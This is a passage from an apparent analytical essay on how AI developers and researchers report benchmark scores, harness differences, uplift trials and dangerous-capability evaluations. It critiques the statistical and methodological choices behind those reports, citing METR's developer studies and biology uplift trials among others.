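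By November 2026, several newer models from three companies had scored above 96%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, although the foundation promises in its testing policy to label the harness behind each result. A reader who calculates the rate of progress from that column will mistake some of the effect of changing the harness for progress in the models.

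### Many answers against one

When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared scores based on different numbers of answers per question. It reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Gemini wrote 32 answers to each question and gave the majority answer when enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 saw five worked examples and answered once.

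| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 sampled answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google's technical report contained all four figures. Gemini was 2.7 points behind with one method and 2.7 points ahead with the other, but the headline comparison used one score from each method, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points. The matched 32-answer comparison would have supported the narrower claim that Gemini gains more from repeated sampling.

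In February 2025, xAI published a chart of its Grok 3 models' scores on a mathematics competition. The chart included scores based on the most common of 64 answers for Grok but not for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, so those scores were not comparable. When each model gave a single answer, the Grok models scored below o3-mini-high. An OpenAI employee called the chart misleading. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

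Academic machine learning had the same problem before either launch. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that use machine learning to simulate fluids (*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, 2024). They judged that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline.

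A speed comparison in this field is fair only if both methods are about equally accurate. Suppose a standard solver needs 100 seconds for a very precise answer and 2 seconds for a rough one. A machine-learning model that gives an equally rough answer in 1 second is twice as fast, but its developers could compare it with the precise run and claim it is 100 times as fast. A standard solver can also be a weak baseline because a much faster solver exists.

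The 79% depends on the reviewers' judgement of what counted as a strong baseline, and it covers one specialised field, so it can't show how often commercial developers compare against weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim blame researchers' freedom to choose and a general preference for positive results, neither of which requires an intention to mislead. A machine-learning specialist, for example, may not know the best numerical method.

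### Which tasks and benchmarks reach the table

Developers also choose which benchmarks to include in the table, and sometimes which tasks to run within a benchmark. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran 477 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI reports that it left out the rest for infrastructure reasons, since each problem needs its own working software environment, and these are hard to build and maintain.

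OpenAI reported a score of 69.1% for o3, which is about 330 of 477 problems, with 23 left out. Its score on the full set of 500 would be between 65.9%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, and 70.5%, if it solved them all. The omission could therefore have raised o3's score by up to 3.2 points or lowered it by up to 1.4. This doesn't make a comparison unfair when both models skipped the same problems, but it can when the other model's score covers all 500.

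Independent evaluators leave out problems too. Epoch AI excludes 16, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and failed all 16. It expects a much smaller effect, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. Under the stricter rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks with missing results count as wrong. This removes any temptation to skip hard tasks, but it also penalises a model for a technical fault.

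Two evaluators sometimes use different versions of the same benchmark. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI on why its score for o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. ARC Prize added that the publicly released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before the launch.

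Developers add and drop whole benchmarks between launches. OpenAI featured SWE-bench Verified when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, but the Astra table does not include it. Developers may have good reasons to drop a benchmark, for example if its tests are faulty, its answers have leaked, or the best models all score near the top. A reader can't tell whether a benchmark was dropped for one of these reasons or because of a poor result unless the developer explains the omission or somebody else runs the missing test.

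A chart shown at the GPT-5 launch also misled more through its bar heights than through its data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes how the chart gave o3's 69.1% and GPT-4o's 30.8% bars of the same height, so GPT-5's 74.9% looked far higher than both. The error looks more careless than deliberate, since the correct numbers were printed on the bars.

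The reasons for empty cells also matter. OpenAI left Claude Fable out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the model refused most of the questions. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have made Astra's lead look larger, so the omission was more generous to Claude Fable.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer may train several variants of a model, test them all and publish only the best score, much as a trial might report only the best of many subgroups. Suppose each variant would score 60% on average, and each measured score has an independent chance error of typically 2 points. If an equally good rival takes the test once, the developer's published score tends to be higher because it is the best of several attempts.

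| Variants tested | Expected published score | Chance of beating the equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 91% |
| 27 | 64.0% | 96% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If ten variants and one rival are all equally good, each of the eleven is equally likely to come top, so the top scorer is one of the ten variants 10 times in 11.

In practice the variants will differ in quality, so choosing the best one is also sensible engineering. If their true scores vary by a typical 2 points as well, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. Testing the chosen variant again and publishing only the new score would remove the half that is due to chance.

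Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could test several variants there privately before a release and retract scores they did not want. In the paper's most extreme case, one provider tested 27 private variants. The original version identified that provider as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4.

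Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing model developer. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, they noticed that the arena was showing their own model, Aya Expanse, to fewer visitors than it showed proprietary models. When they asked the organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some providers were testing multiple variants in private.

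In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers for their feedback and said it planned improvements. According to *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*, a post by LayerLens, a company that sells evaluations, LMArena argued that every developer was equally free to submit several variants, and that publishing final scores and open data made the arena transparent.

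Giving every company the same freedom to test variants privately would make the arena fair among companies that test the same number. A small laboratory with only one model to submit would still compete against rivals that had each picked the highest scorer of ten variants, which would owe part of its score to luck. Publishing final scores wouldn't solve this, because readers would also need to know how many variants each company had tested. The effect of luck would fade if the arena rated each released model only on new votes, but not if it also counted votes from the private round.

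A published score may also come from a version of the model that customers never get. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) recalls 2025 reports that Meta had published Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

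### Scores that changed after the launch

A company can also rerun the same model under different conditions. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra post and found that several scores had changed within hours after the post was first published on 3 September.

| Measure | First copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
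| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent-vulnerability ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told her that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, offered a less charitable explanation: "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to maximise the score. They also complained that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since the model and its settings often change in the final days before a launch. He wanted companies to state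 what had changed whenever they revise a score.

The changes did not consistently favor Astra. Lowering Claude's mathematics score helped Astra, but doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. The hallucination rates fell for both OpenAI models, which narrowed the gap between them in points but widened it as a ratio. OpenAI also raised two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional.

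Some of the swings were also less dramatic than they look. The FrontierMath percentages closely fit a set of 41 problems, and if there were 41, Claude's ten-point fall was a difference of four problems. OpenAI has since restored the 87.8%. It has also changed Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, and explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns held the model back and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

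OpenAI changed its ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch, from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. These are Astra's adapter scores at max and high effort, respectively, in ARC Prize's results. OpenAI may therefore have switched from the highest effort setting to the best-scoring one, which would fit its stated rule of reporting the maximum score at any effort. The maximum of six single runs includes some luck, as does the best of several variants, but here luck could have added only a point or so because all six scores were above 96%.

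### How much developers disclose

OpenAI's footnotes at least let a reader find the mismatches. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, including Hardy, 2026) audits how often public results come with the information needed to find such mismatches. It covers about 102,000 results from developers, leaderboards and independent evaluators, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

They first looked for the minimum information needed to rerun a test, such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum answer length. For tests of multi-step tasks, they also looked for details such as the harness. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The length limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

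Developers disclosed less than third parties about the same tests. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported a score, third parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave 0.0%. This comparison is more informative than an overall average because it holds the models and benchmarks constant. The zero may still understate what developers disclosed, because the audit works from structured records, and a setting mentioned only in a footnote could be missing from the database.

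Reuel and colleagues could seldom compare scores from different reporters, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs. Among the pairs with several reporters, 7.2% had scores that diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The rate was much higher, at 51.9%, among 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric. This second rate has a different denominator and covers a tiny part of the database, so it does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, and two honest runs on a benchmark with 200 questions can easily differ by 5 points.

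Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for multi-step tasks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The harness also matters most for multi-step tasks, and the audit found that every result of this kind lacked a record of the evaluation plan and its limits. When a developer identifies its harness, outsiders can use it to check the score. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results using OpenAI's Codex software.

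## What happens when AI is tested with people or against them?

When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, it could rerun the older models under the new conditions. Researchers can't do this in an uplift study, which compares people with and without access to an AI system, because participants who repeat a task already have experience with it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that testing another model would mean recruiting a new group of participants, which isn't always realistic. Comparing the new model's users with controls from an earlier study is cheaper, but the conditions may have changed since then.

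### Why the arms don't stand still

Paskov and colleagues held their 16 interviews in July and August 2025. They had approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong in uplift studies, but not of how often it does.

The AI system can change during a study. One expert was designing a cybersecurity experiment around public models that could run code and install tools. One of these models then began to refuse many more requests, and its earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants start at different times, some will use the old version and others the new one, though both have the same name.

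The control arm can change too, because many studies allow it to use the internet, and ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers. Control participants can also open a chatbot in another tab. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control arm usually can't get the drug. If a share *q* of the controls use AI and gain as much from it as the AI arm does, then

*measured uplift = (1 − q) × true uplift*

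If AI adds 20 points and a quarter of the control group uses it, the measured difference will be 15 points. Participants can also shrink this difference by passing on what they learned from the AI to people in the other arm.

People's skills also change, so the same participants might do better with an identical model after six more months of practice with AI. Using controls from an earlier study would then bias the comparison in the same way as non-concurrent controls in a platform trial. The bias would equal the earlier controls' share of the control arm times the change in performance.

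Updating the controls creates a different problem. Suppose people score 5 points higher with each new model than with the previous one. Four studies in a row, each with up-to-date controls, would each report a small uplift of 5 points, even though people would now score 20 points higher than before the first model. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem. Neither comparator is wrong, but readers need to know which one the researchers used.

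### METR's first experiment with developers

Sometimes the control arm changes because people no longer want to be in it, as METR found when it repeated an experiment with software developers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR reported the original experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because every developer worked in both conditions, differences in skill between developers did not distort the comparison.

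Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%. The experiment ran from February to June 2025 and tested the tools of that period on people who already knew their code very well.

### The second experiment

METR (2026) started a new study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier one. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks.

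| Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 returning | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR also considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

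More developers now said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Randomisation can't correct for this because the withheld tasks never reach either arm. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would shorten 60 of them by 10% and the other 40 by 50%, an average saving of 26%. If he withholds half of the 40, the study will measure an average saving of 20% on the remaining 80. That is a fair estimate for those 80 tasks but too low for all 100.

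Some developers also didn't finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his. This threatens the comparison more directly, because it can leave the two arms with different kinds of tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks when they couldn't use AI, the average time without AI would look too short, and AI would look less useful than it is. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

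The pay cut, from $150 to $50 an hour, probably made the selection worse. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. But pay and expectations changed between the same two experiments, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. The first experiment gives reason to doubt this, because developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. If they were equally mistaken about the withheld tasks, leaving out those tasks would have biased the result less than METR fears, or even in the other direction.

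TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's released data to estimate a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers may therefore have had some ability to predict where AI would help more, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others and did not calculate the uncertainty. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually well. TFD deliberately favoured high values, so the 20% is better treated as a rough test of how much selection could matter than as a corrected estimate.

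The time measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had AI agents, or that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. Time per task does not capture these differences.

### How the 18% travelled alone

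Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts claiming that METR's follow-up experiment had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure was the result for one subgroup. METR had published it with its interval, next to the 4% result, and said that the data were unreliable.

The 18% saving comes from the ten returning developers, out of 57 in total. A rough interaction test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference between returning and new developers, so chance could easily explain it. Weighting the two results by their precision gives a saving of about 6%, the same as TFD's estimate for the whole sample.

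The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter doesn't cleanly measure progress in AI. The first figure covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who came back for a third of the pay and could withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It is still reasonable to look at the returning developers separately, since they had also worked under the earlier conditions.

The posts also described an 18% reduction in task time as an 18% "productivity boost." A developer who takes 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in an hour (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). The posts therefore understated the implied gain, though they greatly overstated how certain it was.

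METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. If METR chose the tasks, developers could not withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. People who dislike working without AI would then have even more reason to refuse, and the experiment would need more developers to detect the same effect.

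### Biology studies, where a null result is the good news

Developers also run uplift studies to test whether a model would help someone cause harm with biology. A drug trial's sponsor usually wants its drug to beat the control, but an AI developer that wants to release a model has a commercial incentive to find no uplift. Small samples, strict corrections for multiple testing and control participants who secretly use AI all make a null result more likely. That would usually hurt a drug sponsor, but it can make an AI model look safer than it is.

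OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. Average accuracy out of 10 was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

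OpenAI doesn't say when it recruited the participants, but it says it randomly assigned half of each group to the control arm, so these controls did not come from an earlier study. Control participants could be disqualified for using generative AI, including AI built into search engines, and proctors watched the experts' screens in person.

The experts gained more than the students, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. The larger gain could have come from the experts' knowledge, the different model or chance.

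### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI tested each of its five measures on each task, separately for experts and students, and applied a Bonferroni correction. If it counted all 50 of these comparisons, a result needed a p-value of 0.001 or less to be significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

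The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the footnote contained the real result. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible findings without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. He thought the mistake was probably inadvertent, but complained that OpenAI had not reported the p-value.

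The correction makes a real effect much easier to miss in a study this small. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. By a standard calculation, a single one-sided test with 25 people in each arm would detect that effect about 87% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about a third of the time at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged that standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could be much worse.

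Marcus is right that one test of total accuracy was the natural way to answer the main question. But an uncorrected test is most convincing if the researchers chose it before seeing the data, and OpenAI doesn't say that it did. Another of his arguments is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in one analysis, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able participants in one arm could have raised its results on every task.

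Marcus also pointed to a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time. He picked this task from five, too. He called for a larger study with one pre-registered test, and did not claim that the point was settled.

Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the core objection to OpenAI's report concerned the correction, and asked whether such studies should look beyond statistical significance. They should when the results inform a safety decision. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-4 may have helped the experts somewhat, but the study was too small to show how much, or to rule out a worrying amount. OpenAI made a similar point further down the same post, but a hurried reader will remember the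 phrase "at most a mild uplift".

### The trials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has reported uplift trials in several system cards. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

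A comparison between two groups of nine can detect only very large effects. If participants' scores typically vary by 20 percentage points, the group averages would have to differ by about 20 points for the result to be significant. One unusually high or low score in the control group could move its average by several points. A ratio between the groups would be even less stable, because the control average is its denominator.

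Anthropic has used different uplift trials for different models. The trial for Claude Opus 4 was about acquiring a weapon, the card for Opus 4.5 has a virology trial, and the card for Opus 4.6 includes one in "creative biology". There are good reasons to make tests harder as models improve, but uplift figures from different cards can't then be compared directly.

An outside summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for controls to 0.68 for people using an agentic version of Mythos. It also reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Part of the agentic version's lead may come from its harness.

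The value of these comparisons depends on when each group took part. If Anthropic recruited all the groups together and assigned people to them at random, the difference between the models is a fair estimate. If the controls or the Opus 4.6 users came from an earlier trial, the Mythos users may have had more practice with AI or better search tools, and the difference would include the effects of those changes. Future of Life Institute's description of the Opus 4 trial lists the groups, the time limit and the graders, but not the recruitment dates or whether the controls were new, so readers can't assume the groups took part at the same time.

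The problem is not unique to Anthropic. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done" from developers' model cards, including whether participants had a day or a week. In biology evaluations, developers have a legitimate security reason to withhold the tasks and grading rubric, but publishing recruitment dates and group sizes would not help anyone make a weapon.

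### The independent trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in a physical laboratory. They randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI models from three developers. Both arms worked over the same eight weeks of summer 2025, so every control was concurrent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

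The team took unusual care to keep AI out of the control arm, giving participants restricted laptops and phones and blocking chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Only 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before randomisation, so the arms did not differ in training.

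The AI arm gained two new models during the trial: GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Everyone in that arm got access at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair, but it tests the range of models these developers offered over the summer rather than one fixed model. According to a post on METR's website by one of the trial's organisers, four frontier models were launched during the trial.

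The primary outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) achieved it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result shows no benefit from AI, but it is compatible with AI having more than doubled novices' chances.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They state this limitation, and a reader who cites the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices would be ignoring it.

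The team saw that completions were rare, so it then combined the results from all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model, an analysis the abstract labels post hoc. For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it, which is the source of the "1.4 times" estimate. The 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

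Combining tasks is reasonable when data are scarce, but it changes the question. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because it also uses participants' results on the individual tasks. If AI helps with an easier task but not the hardest one, the average can rise without anyone becoming more likely to finish the whole sequence. So the 1.4 estimate is a good reason for another trial, but it can't replace the primary result.

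In the cell culture task, the result depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). This second comparison excludes people after randomisation, and those who drop out of one arm may differ from those who drop out of the other. Its p-value would also miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for the four individual tasks. The claim in the paper's discussion that AI "did improve" performance on this task goes further than the main analysis supports, although participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

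Studies on a computer can produce very different results from studies in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without it. The study had one group of 47 people, who typically did one task each, and another of 10, who did many tasks over two months. A thousand answers from ten people provide less evidence than one answer each from a thousand people, because one person's answers tend to be similar in quality.

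The organiser who wrote on METR's website proposes a large trial about every six months, because the novice trial took a team of four more than a year and developers often have only days or weeks before a release. He also imagines a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. This would be a platform trial, and researchers would need to treat its early controls with the same caution as those in medicine.

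### Comparing AI with experts

Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people. Other studies compare AI against people, and in those the evaluator decides which people to test and how much of their normal working environment to take away.

In 2025, Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori and colleagues report in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. Microsoft said it set these limits to allow a fair comparison with raw human performance.

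Taking away reference books from both sides disadvantages the doctors more than the AI. A general doctor with a puzzling case would normally look up the symptoms or send the patient to a specialist, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of medical literature in training. Microsoft's system also simulated a panel of doctors discussing each case, while the real doctors worked individually.

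The experiment supports the claim that the system outperforms an unaided general doctor in knowledge and reasoning about rare diseases. It doesn't show that patients would get four times as many correct diagnoses if the system replaced their doctors. Testing that would require comparing the system with doctors who have their usual resources and see their usual mix of patients. An additional arm of doctors using the system would probably be the most useful one for a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

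In August 2026, Anthropic published results for its automated researchers (AI agents that carry out research) alongside results for 28 people. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, and it should not be read as one. Research is especially hard to compare fairly because an AI agent can make many attempts in parallel and keep the best, while a person may have time for only one. Giving both sides the same number of hours or the same budget would not make them equal, unless that is the claim under test.

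### What a fair human comparator needs

The evaluator first has to decide what the AI would replace. One expert gave Paskov and colleagues the example of AI coding assistants, which came after programmers had used autocomplete for years. If the control arm worked without autocomplete, the measured benefit of the assistant would include the benefit of autocomplete.

The participants should also resemble the people the claim is about. One researcher used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive, so the results may not apply to law firms. In safety studies, the people of most interest are would-be attackers, whom researchers cannot recruit, so students or professionals stand in for them. These substitutes may be less determined than real attackers, or less patient with a model that keeps making mistakes.

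Participants in both arms need a reason to do their best. A bonus for good results will probably make them try harder, but it also gives controls more reason to cheat by using AI. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, such as monitoring, blocking websites, keeping the two arms apart and offering an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Researchers can then check how much the conclusions change when they exclude those participants, as Hong and colleagues did.

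It is easy to overlook how practice affects what people get out of a model. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. A short study of beginners measures what they get out of a model today, but someone deciding whether to release it also needs to know what people will get out of it after a year of practice. Finding out may require testing experienced users.

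Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they work. Graders don't need to know, though long, tidy answers may reveal who used AI. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, but it could not tell whether they had found more information or just written more of it down.

Recruiting the arms together and recording the model version would prevent much of the drift. These steps would not settle whether the control group should have AI, now that many people use it every day. Researchers could compare the new model both with no AI and with the AI tools people already use, as in the three-arm drug trials that E10 recommends. A safety team may need both results. METR's experience suggests that the arm without AI will be the hardest to fill.

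## What can a developer's safety report leave out?

As in the biology uplift studies, a developer benefits from a low score on most tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or making weapons. In a launch table, where a high score looks better, faults in the testing can make a rival's model look weak. The same faults can make the developer's own model look safe in a safety report.

One such fault is allowing the model only a few attempts. A model that completes a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep trying, so the 65% figure is usually closer to the real risk.

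Testing a model only with its safeguards switched on can also make it appear less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards), as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

A very strong human comparator can also make a model look safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 0.59 on a test of practical virology, where human experts averaged 0.221. But the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether the model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 could not. The company chose this comparator because it considers such scarce expertise the main barrier to novel weapons. It also has a lower threshold for known weapons, which covers help to people with basic technical training, and it treats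 Opus 5 as having crossed it.

### Under-measurement without bad faith

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools and extra attempts. Mistakes in elicitation nearly always lower the score, and testers look harder for them when they want a high score. Engineers will probably check the test software if a new model does badly on a benchmark they plan to publish at launch, but they may not if it does badly on a weapons test, where a low score is welcome. A missed mistake then makes the model look safer than it is, even though nobody decided to hide anything.

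*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that commercial incentives lead developers to design evaluations that confirm a model is ready to launch, when they should look for as many failures as possible. But poor elicitation also occurs without that incentive. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes it in academic papers, whose authors usually gain nothing from making a model look weak. It suggests publication delays and limited access to models as possible causes.

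In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities to be low, and began to track such gaps. The disclosure is some evidence of good faith, but readers had to rely on the company's own judgment that the gaps mattered little.

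A low score alone doesn't show whether the testers concealed something, made a mistake or had a weak model. Comparing the safety report with the launch table would help. If a team gave its model 32 attempts and good tools for the launch table, but one attempt and no tools for the weapons test, it knew how to get more out of the model. Internal records would be better evidence of intent, for example if they showed that the team had left a higher-scoring run with better prompts out of the report.

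A positive control could show whether the test was able to find the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability, which serves the same purpose as the established drug in a three-arm trial. If the testers can't get the reference model to show the capability, their failure to find it in the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the procedure worked on them.

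Developers sometimes make choices that go against their incentive to make a model look safe. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score from each test. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice in a safety report, though it would be a reason for suspicion in a launch table.

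### The STREAM standard and three reports from 2025

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts, some from AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the human comparator and how the developer interpreted the results. The checklist covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy it if the developer describes the test fully.

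Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the developers had not promised to follow it. Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations, and the team sent its findings to the companies for comment.

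| Detail | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
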